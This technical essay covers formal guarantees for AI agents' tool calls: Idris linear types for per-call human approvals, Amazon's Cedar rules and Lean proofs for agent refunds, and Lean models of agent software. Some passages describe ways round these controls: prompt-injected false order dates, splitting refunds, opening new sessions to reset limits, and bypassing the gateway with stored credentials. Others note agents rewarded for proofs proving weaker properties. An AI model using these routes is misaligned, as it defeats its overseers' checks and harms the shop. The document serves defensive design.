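checkPIN   : (1 _ : ATM CardInserted) -> (pin : Int)
          -> L1 IO (Res PINCheck (\res => ATM (afterPIN res)))
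dispense   : (1 _ : ATM Session) -> L1 IO (ATM Session)
ejectCard  : HasCard st => (1 _ : ATM st) -> L1 IO (ATM Ready)
shutDown   : (1 _ : ATM Ready) -> L IO ()
```

`L1 IO t` is the type of a program that interacts with the outside world and returns a `t` that the caller must use exactly once. `L IO t` returns an ordinary `t`. `HasCard st` is a proof that the machine holds a card in state `st`, which Idris finds by itself when the state is `CardInserted` or `Session`. `Res` pairs a result with a resource whose type depends on that result. A program for one customer looks like this:

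```idris
runATM : L IO ()
runATM = do
  m <- initATM
  m <- insertCard m
  ok # m <- checkPIN m 1234
  case ok of
    IncorrectPIN => do m <- ejectCard m      -- card back, no cash
                       shutDown m
    CorrectPIN   => do m <- dispense m       -- needs the state Session
                       m <- ejectCard m
                       shutDown m
```

`initATM` returns a machine in the state `Ready`. `insertCard` uses up that machine and returns one in the state `CardInserted`. The program calls both machines `m`, but it could not use the first again even if they had different names.

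The customer enters the PIN at run time, so the compiler can't check whether it is right. `checkPIN` therefore returns an answer, `ok`, and a machine of type `ATM (afterPIN ok)`. While `ok` is unknown, this type is not `ATM Session`, so the program can't call `dispense` until it inspects `ok`. In the `CorrectPIN` branch, Idris evaluates `afterPIN CorrectPIN` to `Session` and accepts the call. Both branches must then eject the card, because `shutDown` requires the state `Ready`.

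Without linearity, the states would not be enough, because a program could eject the card and then use the old `m`, whose type is still `ATM Session`, to dispense more money. Since `m` is linear, a program that has used it to eject the card cannot use it again.

These types permit some programs a bank would not want. After a wrong PIN, the machine returns to the state `CardInserted`, so a program that tries all 10,000 four-digit PINs would compile. A programmer could rule that out by putting the number of remaining attempts into the state. `dispense` also leaves the session open and has no amount in its type, so the types don't limit how much cash one customer can take.

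*Idris 2* uses the same method for two programs that exchange messages. In its example, a client asks a server to add two numbers or reverse a string, and the request determines what each side sends next. Idris computes the types of both ends from one description of the protocol, so the client cannot send a string when the server expects numbers. Brady assumes that neither process stops early and that every message arrives. A full library for distributed systems would also have to handle timeouts and malformed messages.

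### What "exactly once" promises

The type `f : (1 x : a) -> b` guarantees that `f` uses `x` exactly once if the program uses `f x` exactly once. It doesn't restrict what the caller does with `x`. The caller can pass an unrestricted variable to a linear function many times, and other copies of it may already exist.

*Linear Haskell* (2017) contrasts this with uniqueness types, found in languages such as Clean and Rust, which guarantee that a function holds the only reference to a value but don't restrict how the function uses it. To get both guarantees in Idris, a library has to control how a resource is created. In the documentation's example, a program can obtain a door only through `newDoor`. The program passes `newDoor` a function, which receives a closed door with quantity 1 and has to delete it before finishing. *Formalization and Implementation of Safe Destination Passing in Pure Functional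 Programming Settings* (2026) calls this technique a linear scope. `initATM` achieves the same by returning its machine through `L1`.

The library also has to hide how it represents the resource. In the documentation, a door is a number wrapped in `MkDoor`, and the number is unrestricted. Code with access to `MkDoor` could unwrap a door, copy the number and make two doors, one open and one closed. Marking the type `export` prevents this, because other modules can then mention the type but not use `MkDoor`.

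Idris counts how often a resource is used in the program text, which can differ from how often it is used when the program runs. According to *Linear Resources* in the Idris 2 documentation, linear code cannot throw exceptions, because the resource's state would be unknown when the exception was caught. Failures, such as a wrong PIN, have to be returned as ordinary results. But linear code can call the library function `die1`, which ends the whole program. If the line that closes a file comes after a call to `die1`, the usage check passes but the line never runs. A function that calls itself forever, passing the machine along each time, also counts as using the machine once, so guaranteeing that the card eventually comes out requires totality as well as linearity, and still assumes that the power stays on.

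### Checking what a model wrote

Idris types can guarantee that a program tests a model's text before acting on it, but not what the text will be, because Idris checks the program before the model has produced any text.

The code below is an illustration and does not come from a deployed system. In it, an agent may read and delete files only in its workspace folder. An ordinary parser has already turned the model's text into an `Action` or reported an error.

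```idris
data Action = Read String | Delete String      -- a tool and a file path

inWorkspace : Action -> Bool                   -- an ordinary run-time test

record ToolCall where
  constructor MkToolCall
  action    : Action
  0 checked : So (inWorkspace action)          -- evidence that the test passed

check : Action -> Either String ToolCall
check a = case choose (inWorkspace a) of
  Left passed => Right (MkToolCall a passed)
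  Right _     => Left "path outside the workspace"
```

The library type `So b` has a value only if `b` is true. The library function `choose` takes the result of a test and returns either evidence that it is true or evidence that it is false. `check` can build a `ToolCall` only if the result is true, and otherwise returns an error.

Much agent software already runs such a test. Here, as with `Fin n`, a programmer cannot forget it. This remains true if they add a second route to the file system, perhaps for retries, as long as that route also takes a `ToolCall`. The evidence has quantity 0, so at run time a `ToolCall` contains only the action. *Builtin Types viewed as Inductive Families* (Allais, 2023) uses the same technique to represent an even number by its half, with an erased proof that twice the half gives the number.

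This evidence shows only that the path passed the `inWorkspace` test. If `inWorkspace` only checks that a path starts with `workspace/`, it will accept `workspace/../secrets.txt`, which leads out of the folder. The Idris 2 documentation suggests `So` mainly for primitive types such as numbers and strings, and otherwise recommends a type of evidence designed for the property. Here, the parser could split the path into folder names and return evidence that none of them is `..`. That would rule out paths like this one, but a link inside the workspace could still point to a file outside it.

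### An approval for one tool call

The illustration continues with a rule that a person must approve each call. One module contains these definitions:

```idris
export data Approval : ToolCall -> Type where      -- constructor hidden
  MkApproval : Approval call

public export data Answer : ToolCall -> Type where
  Refused  : Answer call
  Approved : (1 _ : Approval call) -> Answer call

export ask     : (call : ToolCall) -> L1 IO (Answer call)
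export perform : (call : ToolCall) -> (1 _ : Approval call) -> L IO ()
```

`ask` shows the call to a person and returns the answer. `perform` carries out the call. Since `Approval` takes a `ToolCall`, an approval to delete `workspace/a.txt` and an approval to delete `workspace/b.txt` have different types. The rest of the program can't see `MkApproval`, so it has to get its approvals from `ask`:

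```idris
handle : ToolCall -> L IO ()
handle call = do
  answer <- ask call
  case answer of
    Refused     => pure ()                  -- do nothing
    Approved ok => perform call ok
```

If a programmer changes the last line, the compiler catches these mistakes:

```idris
Approved ok => do perform call ok           -- rejected: ok used twice
                  perform call ok
Approved ok => perform other ok             -- rejected: ok is for call
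Approved ok => pure ()                      -- rejected: ok never used
```

A program that skips `ask` has nothing to pass to `perform` as its second argument, so it doesn't compile either. The rule against unused approvals may be stricter than the programmer wants, because the user might cancel after approving. The module would then need another function, say `withdraw`, that uses up an approval without doing anything.

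The guarantee depends on small details of these types. If the type of `ask` used `L` instead of `L1`, the answer and the approval inside it would be unrestricted, and the version that performs the call twice would compile.

Each approval covers only one attempt, but the action can still happen twice. Suppose `perform` sends the call to another server and gets no reply. The call has used up the approval, so the program has to ask again before it retries. The designer probably wants this, but the first call may have succeeded and only its reply been lost. In that case, if the person approves the retry, the action happens twice. To prevent this, the server would have to recognise repeated requests.

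### Failures that no longer compile

The cash machine and the approval illustrate five kinds of failure that the compiler can exclude:

| Failure | Example | Why Idris rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Use after release | dispensing cash from a machine after shutting it down | shutting it down was its one use |
| Forgotten release | finishing without shutting the machine down | a linear variable has no uses |
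| Skipped step | dispensing cash before checking the PIN | the machine has the wrong state |
| Repeated step | performing a call twice with one approval | a linear variable has two uses |
| Unhandled case | having no code for a refused approval | the function does not cover every answer |

Tests find these failures only on the paths they run, and errors and timeouts are hard to produce on demand. Code review can find them too, if the reviewer checks every place where the program performs a call. With the types above, the reviewer can concentrate on the module that defines `Approval`. That module is part of the trusted base, since a faulty `ask` could return `Approved` without asking anyone. The reviewer also has to search the rest of the program for unsafe functions such as `believe_me`, which can produce an approval that nobody gave.

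### Judgement, changing files and foreign code

An approval has the same type whether the person thought about the request or clicks "yes" on everything. Replacing the person with written rules, for instance in Amazon's policy language Cedar, would make the decisions consistent, but somebody would still have to choose good rules. The types also don't establish whether a call is wise. A call to delete `workspace/results.csv` is well formed and stays inside the workspace, but it may destroy the only copy of a month's work.

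The file can also change between the approval and the deletion. The type identifies the path, not the contents, so a person may approve the deletion of an empty file that another program fills a second later. The tool call could include a fingerprint of the contents, which `perform` would check against the file just before deleting it. The file could still change after that check, but the interval would be much shorter.

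Idris has to call code in another language to delete a file. A programmer declares such a foreign function with a name and an Idris type, and Idris accepts the declaration as correct. The Idris 2 documentation's *FFI Overview* warns, "There is no way for the machine to check this!" If the C function behind `perform` deletes the whole folder, the Idris program still type-checks. Another module can also declare the same C function and call it without any approval. The guarantee therefore covers only calls that go through `perform`. To rule out other routes, a team could search the source for foreign declarations or use the operating system to deny file access to everything else.

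### Idris in deployed systems

There seems to be no public report of a company that relies on Idris in a deployed system. Nicolas U (2016), in *Idris in production?*, asked the language's mailing list about production use. Jan de Muijnck-Hughes, who used Idris for research, knew of no company using it in production. In May 2026, the Idris home page credited research grants and named no industrial users. A company could still use the language without announcing it.

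The Idris 2 documentation's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes Idris as "primarily a research project" and linearity as an experimental feature. The standard library mostly leaves linearity out, because a function with a linear argument cannot be used everywhere an ordinary function can. If the library declared the identity function linear, programmers could no longer use `map` to apply it to each element of a list.

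Idris 2's compiler is a substantial program in the language, and its developers say that writing it in Idris removed significant sources of bugs. They give no count, and a compiler is weak evidence of how linear protocols would work in a service with many users. Projects that model agent software, such as Lean4Agent, have used Lean instead. Rust, which companies use widely, can implement part of the approval example. Its ownership rules can stop a program from using an approval twice, but not from discarding one unused, and its types cannot normally refer to a particular tool call that arrives at run time.

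## Amazon's Cedar: a proved model of the rules for agents' tool calls

A person can approve the occasional deletion, but a shop whose agents handle thousands of requests a day would want written rules to decide most of them. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a product for this, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. A gateway between an agent and its tools checks each tool call against the customer's rules and allows or refuses it. The product became generally available in thirteen regions on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

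Customers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions that AWS also uses in other products. Nvidia is adopting Cedar for OpenShell, its software for confining agents. One reason, according to Raman's *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (2026), is that a program can always work out how two sets of Cedar rules compare.

### One refund, from the model's output to the decision

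Suppose a support agent is about to refund a customer $450. The language model writes a tool call, which consists of the name of the refund tool and its arguments, including the amount. The agent's software sends this to the gateway together with a login token. From the two, the gateway builds a Cedar request with four parts: the principal (who is asking), the action (which tool), the resource (here, the gateway itself) and the context (the arguments). A rule for such requests, adapted from Brooker (2026), in *Agent Safety is a Box*, looks like this:

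```cedar
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"process_refund",     // only this tool
  resource == Gateway::"refund-gateway"   // only through this gateway
) when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&         // the login has a username,
  principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent" &&   // the right one,
  context.input.amount < 500              // and the refund is small
};
```

The request satisfies this rule if the username matches, because 450 is less than 500. Unless the request also satisfies a `forbid` rule, Cedar returns "allow" and the gateway passes the call to the refund tool. No `permit` rule applies to a $600 refund, so the gateway refuses the call.

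The username comes from the login token, so the language model can't change it. The model also can't get past the limit, even if a customer has hidden instructions in a message and the model follows them. Brooker, an engineer at AWS, argues that this kind of control has to be outside the agent. People use agents because they are flexible, and it is hard to get strong guarantees by restricting the agent itself.

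### Seven proved properties

Cedar's developers wrote its central parts both in Lean and in Rust, which AWS uses for the production version. The evaluator works out whether a request satisfies a rule, the authorizer combines the results into a decision, and the validator checks rules for mistakes before anyone uses them. The Lean model of these parts has 1,673 lines and the proofs about it have 5,714, according to Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*. Simplified to return only the decision, the authorizer is:

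```lean
def isAuthorized req entities policies :=
  let forbids := satisfiedPolicies .forbid policies req entities
  let permits := satisfiedPolicies .permit policies req entities
  if forbids.isEmpty && !permits.isEmpty   -- no forbid, some permit
  then .allow
  else .deny
```

Here `policies` are the rules and `entities` is the data about users and resources. The function collects the `forbid` rules and the `permit` rules that the request satisfies. It allows the request only if the first collection is empty and the second is not. The developers proved seven properties of the model:

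| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Forbid overrides permit | If a request satisfies any `forbid` rule, the decision is "deny" |
| Default deny | If it satisfies no `permit` rule, the decision is "deny" |
| Explicit allow | If the decision is "allow", the request satisfied some `permit` rule |
| Order independence | Reordering or repeating rules does not change the decision |
| Sound slicing | Evaluating only the rules relevant to a request gives the same decision as evaluating all of them |
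| Validation soundness | A rule that the validator accepts never causes a type error |
| Termination | Every function finishes |

The proof of the first property takes three steps, which AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* explains. In simplified form:

```lean
theorem forbid_trumps_permit :
    (∃ p ∈ policies, p.effect = .forbid ∧ satisfied p req entities)
    → isAuthorized req entities policies = .deny := by
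  intro h                       -- assume there is such a rule
  unfold isAuthorized           -- insert the definition above
  simp [forbids_not_empty h]    -- the "if" must take its else branch
```

The second and third lines are the statement that if the request satisfies some `forbid` rule, the decision is "deny". `intro` assumes the first half and names it `h`. `unfold` replaces `isAuthorized` with its definition. `simp` then uses a smaller theorem, proved separately, that the list `forbids` can't be empty when such a rule exists. The condition after `if` is therefore false, which leaves `.deny`. The proof holds for any number of rules and any request.

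An authorizer that refused every request would also have all seven properties, so they can't be the whole specification. The Lean model excludes such an authorizer. It is short enough to read, and the developers treat it as the definition of correct behaviour.

Validation soundness took the most work, with 4,686 lines of proof and 18 person-days. It matters for security because Cedar ignores any rule whose evaluation causes an error, so an error in a `forbid` rule can let through a request that the rule was meant to block. The validator catches mistakes such as writing `resource.pwner` instead of `resource.owner` in a `forbid` rule, as long as requests have the form that the developer declared.

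The guarantee does not cover arithmetic overflow, which *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) lists among the errors that can occur during evaluation. For example, a `forbid` rule might apply when the refund plus the shipping cost exceeds 500. If the language model supplies an enormous integer for either amount, the sum overflows and Cedar ignores the rule. The limit is safer as a condition in the `permit` rule, where an error leads to a refusal.

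The proofs depend on little besides Lean's kernel, and other programs have repeated the kernel's checks. Lean's *Test "cedar"* lists several independent checkers that accept a 15.9-million-line export of the whole Cedar development, some in about ten seconds.

### What the tests found and what they missed

These theorems are about the Lean model, not the Rust code that makes the decisions. Disselkoen and colleagues check the Rust code against the model by differential random testing, which means running both on random rules, data and requests and comparing the results. They use the term "verification-guided development" for this combination of proofs about a model and tests of the production code against it. AWS does not release a new version of Cedar until the model, proofs and tests are up to date.

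The developers run each test for six hours a day, which in most cases generates millions of inputs. If a program invented the rules, data and requests in each input independently, most rules would refer to things that do not exist, and the tests would mainly exercise the code for handling errors. One of Cedar's generators therefore first creates a schema (a list of the types of user, resource and action) and then data, rules and requests that fit it. Even so, 35.5% of the conditions it produced in a typical run were just `true` or `false`. The developers added a generator that reduced this to 9.7%.

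Cedar's parser, which reads the text of a rule, and its formatter, which tidies that text, have no Lean model. For these the developers used property-based testing, which checks on random inputs that a stated property holds. For instance, printing a rule and reading it back should give the same rule. Together the two kinds of test found 21 bugs:

| Component | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and authorizer | 6 | The Rust code accepted octal numbers in internet addresses and the model did not |
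| Validator | 7 | It ignored parts of some type names |
| Parser | 6 | It misread some text patterns |
| Formatter | 2 | It dropped comments |

Writing the model and the proofs exposed four more bugs, all in the validator. One made the validator run forever on certain inputs. Random tests had missed it because such inputs are extremely unlikely, but the developers found it because Lean requires a proof that every function terminates. They found the other three when they tried and failed to prove validation soundness.

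In at least one of the 21 cases, the formal model was wrong. It rejected `::`, a valid way to write the all-zero internet address. None of the seven properties concerns how to read an address, so this error could not have made a proof fail. Differential testing can find errors in the model as well as in the program, because it compares the two and they were written independently.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed. For three of them, including the endless loop, the generators never produced an input that triggered the bug. The other six were in parts the tests did not cover, such as the handling of malformed rules. The most worrying was a mistake in how the Rust evaluator implemented `in`, the operation that tests whether a user belongs to a group. A wrong result from `in` can give someone access they should not have, even though the theorem that forbid overrides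 permit would still be true of the Lean model.

The 3/*n* bound doesn't apply to clean runs of these tests, because the fuzzing tool steers its inputs towards code it has not yet run. An attacker who controls what the language model writes can also choose the arguments that reach Cedar.

### Why the production code has no proof

Lean can compile the model to C, so AWS could in principle have run the proved code itself. Disselkoen and colleagues decided against it, partly because few developers know Lean and it lacks many libraries that production software needs. To investigate a failure, an engineer might also have to step through generated C and work out which line of Lean it came from. C lacks protection against memory errors, so a bug in Lean's compiler could create a security hole. The Lean authorizer was faster than the Rust version, taking a median of 6 microseconds per test input compared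 with 10, so speed was not the obstacle.

The Cedar team also considered proving the Rust code correct directly. In 2024 they found that the tools for this could not handle much of Rust's standard library, supported only some styles of code and had trouble with large programs. That judgement is already dated. According to Lean (2026), a Microsoft team now verifies code in its cryptographic library SymCrypt, and Google's zerocopy team is building a way to verify the parts of Rust programs that bypass the language's safety checks. Google's team uses Lean with Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust into a form suitable for proofs. Cedar has not adopted direct proof so far. Torlak still describes a Lean model and a Rust implementation, with extensive random testing to compare the two.

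### Finding bad rules with a solver

A perfect authorizer will faithfully apply a bad rule. Cedar Analysis, which AWS released in 2025, looks for mistakes in the rules. It translates them into a logical formula and passes this to an SMT solver, a program that decides automatically whether a formula can be satisfied. The solver searches all possible requests at once:

| Question | What the solver looks for |
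|---|---|
| Does this rule allow nothing? | A request that it allows |
| Does it allow everything? | A request that it does not allow |
| Are two sets of rules equivalent? | A request that only one of them allows |

If no such request exists, the answer is yes. Otherwise, the solver's result provides a counterexample.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives examples of flawed rules. A rule that permits refunds for customers whose tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum" allows nothing, because a customer has only one tier and the condition should use "or". A rule that permits a discount on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items allows the discount on every order. Rules can also conflict. If one rule permits Gold customers refunds below $100 and another forbids them refunds below $500, the first rule never allows a refund.

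Comparing the old and new versions of a set of rules catches subtler errors. One rule in the AWS post permits discounts on orders of 50 or more items, except for limited editions. An edit narrows the exception to limited editions in quantities above 200. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount it was previously refused, even though the added condition looks like a restriction. Cedar Analysis reports that the new rules are more permissive.

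AgentCore runs checks of this kind when a customer attaches rules to a gateway, and it rejects the change if the checks find an error. It also runs them on rules that a language model has drafted from an English description. Such mistakes are easy to overlook. Torlak ran a demonstration tool on eight example applications published by Cedar's own developers and found possible mistakes in three.

These results depend on the translation into formulas being correct. In 2024, part of that translation had been proved correct on paper. Torlak has since proved in Lean that the full translation and five analyses built on it are sound and complete. This means that when an analysis reports that a set of rules refuses every request, no request gets through (soundness), and that any counterexample it reports is real (completeness). The model has 2,239 lines and the proofs have 21,747, and together they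 took 663 hours of work.

The central theorem is that translating a rule and then filling in the details of a particular request gives the same answer as evaluating the rule on that request. Torlak first tried to prove this in one piece in the verification language Dafny, but the attempt took about 8,000 lines for only part of Cedar, and they were fragile and hard to maintain. The Lean proof splits the theorem in two. First, filling in the details before translating gives the same result as filling them in afterward. Second, translating a rule with the details already filled in gives exactly what Cedar's evaluator would compute. The central theorem follows from these two results in four lines.

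The proof assumes that the solver is correct. It also doesn't cover the service that AWS runs, because developers rewrote the translator and analyses in Rust for production. As with the authorizer, they test the Rust version daily against the Lean version.

### Many small refunds

Cedar evaluates each request separately. The rule above stops a refund of $600, but it allows two refunds of $300, or a hundred of $499. Brooker's example of a useful limit, one refund per order, depends on past refunds, which an ordinary Cedar rule has no access to.

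In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to an agent's earlier calls, and AgentCore supports it. A rule can, for example, require an approval before a sale or cap a running total. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes how easily such a cap can fail. If the limit is $5,000 and an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment, a rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because the total is still zero when each request arrives. Changing one word makes the rule add up requests instead, and it then blocks the third transfer.

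Cedar Analysis can't check conditions about the past, so customers lose the formal analysis for these rules. The history also covers only one session. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that the caller supplies the session's identifier and that a new session starts a new count. A limit of three refunds per session therefore doesn't cap the total number of refunds if the agent's software can open unlimited sessions.

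### When Cedar decides correctly and harm follows

AWS's documentation page *Understanding Cedar policies* requires refunds to be "limited to $500 or less", but its rule tests `amount < 500` and so refuses a refund of exactly $500. The mistake is harmless, but Cedar Analysis would not report it, because the rule allows some requests, refuses others and contradicts nothing. Comparing the rule with one that uses `<=` would show the difference at $500, but someone would first have to write that correct version. The rule also accepts an amount of −10,000, and whether that matters depends on what the refund tool does with a negative number.

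A call can also satisfy a sensible rule and still do damage. The agent may refund $450 to a customer who was not entitled to it, or email incorrect advice to the intended recipient. A tool may also do more than its name suggests. Brooker notes that restricting access to tools works only if nobody can misuse a permitted tool to cause unexpected side effects.

Some rules depend on facts that the language model supplies. This is usually safe for the amount of a refund, because the tool pays out the same number that Cedar checked. But one rule in the AWS post forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order, and it reads the order date from the arguments of the tool call. If the model gives yesterday's date for an order from last year, by mistake or because a customer tricked it, the rule doesn't block the refund. AgentCore's rules have no access to the shop's order records, so the refund tool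 has to look up the date itself.

Finally, the rules apply only to calls that pass through the gateway. Brooker explains that for agents running on AWS's own servers, ordinary network controls block every other route. Cedar's proofs don't cover those controls or their settings, much as Idris cannot rule out a foreign function that deletes files without an approval. If a developer runs an agent on a laptop with a password for the payment service stored in a file, the agent can bypass Cedar and send a refund straight to the service.

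## Agent software modelled in Lean: the Claude Agent SDK and Lean4Agent

Cedar decides whether a tool call may go ahead, but a larger program runs the agent. That program sends the conversation to the language model, starts the tools and collects their results, often doing several of these at once. The Claude Agent SDK is Anthropic's library for building such programs.

In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, reported using formal methods to find bugs in this library. According to *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), he had the language model Opus 5.5 formalize the code in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for describing systems that change step by step. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests (proposed code changes) that fixed bugs and race conditions. The formal descriptions covered only parts of the library.

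### How a description exposes a race

A race condition is a bug that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. Suppose one part of a program checks that a session is open and then sends a message, while another part can close the session at any moment. The following Lean description is an illustration and does not come from the SDK:

```lean
structure State where
  isOpen  : Bool      -- the session accepts messages
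  checked : Bool      -- the sender has seen that it is open
  lost    : Bool      -- a message went to a closed session

inductive Step : State → State → Prop
  | check (s : State) : s.isOpen = true →
      Step s { s with checked := true }
  | close (s : State) :
      Step s { s with isOpen := false }
  | send (s : State) : s.checked = true →
      Step s { s with checked := false, lost := s.lost || !s.isOpen }
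```

`check` can happen only while the session is open, `close` can happen at any time, and `send` can happen only after a check. The programmer wants to prove that `lost` never becomes true. The proof fails at `send` because `close` can happen between `check` and `send`, which loses a message.

TLA+'s standard tool, TLC, would find this order automatically because it tries every possible sequence of steps, but it can do this only for a system of fixed, finite size. *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of computers electing a leader, which has 38 possible states with three computers and more than a million with nine. A Lean proof can cover any number of computers, but someone has to find the proof.

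Once an engineer has such a sequence, they can try it in the real program. If a message disappears, the bug is real, however Claude came up with the sequence. The value of the 16 fixes therefore doesn't depend on whether Claude described the library accurately. Any claim that the library has no more bugs of this kind does. Suppose Claude had misread the code and described checking and sending as a single step:

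```lean
  | checkAndSend (s : State) : s.isOpen = true → Step s s
```

If this line replaced `check` and `send`, no order of steps would lose a message, and Lean would accept a proof of that, but the real program would still have the race. In Cherny's project, Claude wrote the description, and nobody proved that it matched the code.

### The critique and the missing link

Tolmach and Klaus call the result good news and accept that the bugs were real, but they object to treating it as evidence that the code is now correct. Claude's description of the program is an interpretation, and it can leave out an error path without making the proofs fail. The properties can be wrong too, since an agent rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to prove something weaker.

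Both authors work for Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion that verification still needs experts. But they also cite evidence from the team behind the SysMoBench benchmark. That team asked Claude to describe how the database etcd implements Raft, a protocol that keeps several computers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the description from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Across leading language models, the descriptions scored close to 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the code.

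Tolmach and Klaus suggest three ways to connect a description to its program:

- A translator can produce the description mechanically, using fixed rules for each construct of the programming language. A mistake in a rule then needs fixing only once.
- If the description can run, testers can compare it with the program on random inputs, as Cedar's developers do.
- If the description is deliberately abstract, someone can argue separately that it allows everything relevant that the program can do.

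Cherny does not seem to have replied publicly. Pi's *agent-formal-verify*, a free add-on for coding agents, copies the method and adds a safeguard. It introduces deliberate mistakes and checks whether each property detects them. This exposes properties that are too weak, but it wouldn't expose a description like `checkAndSend`, where the steps are wrong even though the property is fine.

Recordings of real runs can expose that kind of error, as Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) shows with two widely used Raft libraries. Antithesis, a testing company, had Claude Fable 5.2 write TLA+ descriptions of both libraries, and people reviewed the safety properties. It then ran the libraries and checked that the descriptions allowed every recorded sequence of events. In the example above, `checkAndSend` does not allow the sequence check, close, send, so a recording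 of that sequence would reveal the mistake. The team fixed bugs in the code and gaps in the descriptions until every test run conformed and the safety properties were proved. The proofs cover every run the descriptions allow, but the evidence that the code matches the descriptions comes only from the runs Antithesis recorded.

In *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*, McCann (2026) used random tests in the same way to compare a Rocq specification with a commercial system that runs agent workflows. The 188th input exposed a bug in the system's handling of permissions that its unit tests had missed. The specification and the system agreed on more than 70,000 random sequences. If those were independent draws, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 4 in 100,000 on the rate of disagreement for sequences generated the same way.

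### Lean4Agent's three layers

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from a team mostly at the University of Illinois, models the plan that an agent follows rather than the software that runs it. The paper calls this plan a workflow. A typical workflow for fixing a bug has five steps: explore the code, reproduce the bug, fix it, verify the fix and submit the patch. Each step has English instructions for a language model.

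The first layer represents the workflow as a graph. Each step lists the variables it reads and writes, with their types, and Lean checks that every variable a step reads is available to it. One faulty workflow ran four literature searches in parallel and then tried to merge the results. It had no step to pass the results out of the parallel branches, so the merging step could not read them.

The second layer gives each step preconditions, which must hold before it runs, and postconditions, which it should establish. Lean checks that earlier steps in the graph supply what each step needs. In one workflow, a step that collected evidence from a paper produced a list called "snippets", but the step that wrote the answer required "passages" and a "summary", so Lean reported a missing precondition. Other conditions concern what the language model is given. One bug-fixing workflow started every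 step without the earlier conversation, so the step that verified the fix had no details of it.

The third layer searches a recorded run for the step whose postconditions failed. Lean or Python code checks the conditions that a program can decide, such as whether a file exists. A language model judges the rest, such as whether the run contains enough evidence that a fix is comprehensive.

### An assumption that proves too much

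The second layer has to assume something about the language model, because no run exists yet. It assumes that if a step's preconditions hold, the model can establish its postconditions. In the paper's Lean code this is an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof:

```lean
axiom llmExecAxiom
  (semanticNode : SemanticWorkflowNode)        -- any step
  (env : SemanticEnv)                          -- any state of the variables
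  (precond : semanticNode.precond env) :       -- if the preconditions hold,
  ∃ env', semanticNode.postcond env env'       -- a suitable next state exists
```

For ordinary postconditions, the axiom is weaker than it looks. If a step should produce a non-empty text, the axiom guarantees only that some state with a non-empty text exists, not that the model will reach it.

For impossible postconditions, the axiom is far too strong. It applies to every step anyone can define, including one that promises a contradiction:

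```lean
def impossible : SemanticWorkflowNode :=
  { baseNode := default
    precond  := fun _ => True          -- always ready to run
    postcond := fun _ _ => False }     -- promises a contradiction

theorem anything : False :=
  let ⟨_, h⟩ := llmExecAxiom impossible (fun _ => none) trivial
  h
```

`False` is Lean's counterpart of Idris's `Void`. The axiom makes `False` provable, and a proof of `False` can be used to prove any statement. The paper's worked example is unaffected because its proofs don't use the axiom, but a later user who relied on the axiom could prove that a broken workflow was sound. The axiom would be safer if it required evidence that each postcondition is achievable.

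### Where a language model decides

A language model also writes the conditions from the English instructions. Wang and colleagues checked 1,460 conditions by hand and found 36 errors, nearly all of which made a condition too permissive. Correcting them did not change which workflows passed. A program can decide 1,302 of the conditions, and a language model has to judge the other 158.

Even a condition that Lean decides may guarantee little. In one run, an agent had to fix a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. The step meant to verify the fix had five postconditions. Four were labels that nothing checks during a run, including one that marked the step as a verification step. The fifth required the variable `fix_verification_evidence` to be a non-empty string. Lean confirmed that it was, although two tests had failed. Even the text "two tests failed" would have satisfied the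 condition. Lean4Agent caught the problem only because the third layer also checked the test results and queried a language model.

When a language model's verdict becomes a premise, the theorem depends on it. The next example is an illustration, not code from Lean4Agent:

```lean
axiom judged : FixIsComplete patch      -- a language model answered "yes"

theorem ready : ReadyToSubmit patch :=
  readyIf testsPass judged              -- valid even if the answer was wrong
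```

Lean checks that `readyIf` accepts these two premises and that the conclusion follows. If the language model was wrong about the patch, the proof still type-checks, but the patch may not be ready.

### Results and baselines

To test whether the second layer identifies better workflows, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 40 workflows and their conditions. For each of two benchmarks, they randomly picked three workflows that passed the checks and three that failed, and ran them with five other language models. The benchmarks were 50 hard problems from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software, and 100 ELAIP-Bench questions about AI papers.

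| Benchmark | Workflows that passed | Workflows that failed | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified, hard problems | 58.3% | 43.5% | 14.8 points (10.0 to 19.6) |
| ELAIP-Bench | 36.6% | 27.5% | 9.1 points (5.7 to 13.1) |

The baseline is a set of workflows that failed the checks, not another method of checking. All five language models ran the same six workflows on each benchmark, so the results are stronger evidence about those six than about workflows in general.

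A repair experiment gives better evidence because it changed only one thing. In the bug-fixing workflow whose steps could not see the earlier conversation, the team let the steps see it. The success rate rose from 52% to 62% with GPT-5.2 and from 48% to 60% with GLM-5. The team also asked GPT-5.5 to score the workflows directly. Among the bug-fixing workflows, it gave higher average scores to the three that had failed Lean's checks, so the structured checks detected something that a general impression missed.

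A companion tool, LeanEvolve, uses the third layer's diagnosis to rewrite a workflow and then tries the same problem again. On SWE-Bench, this raised the share of problems solved by about 7.5 percentage points, from 56.9% to 64.4% according to the paper's text, or from 58.3% to 65.7% according to its tables. Part of the gain may come from trying a second time after seeing the test errors. On a small set of ELAIP-Bench questions, without test feedback, rewriting with the diagnosis solved about 22% of the initial failures, compared with 15% for rewriting without the diagnosis.

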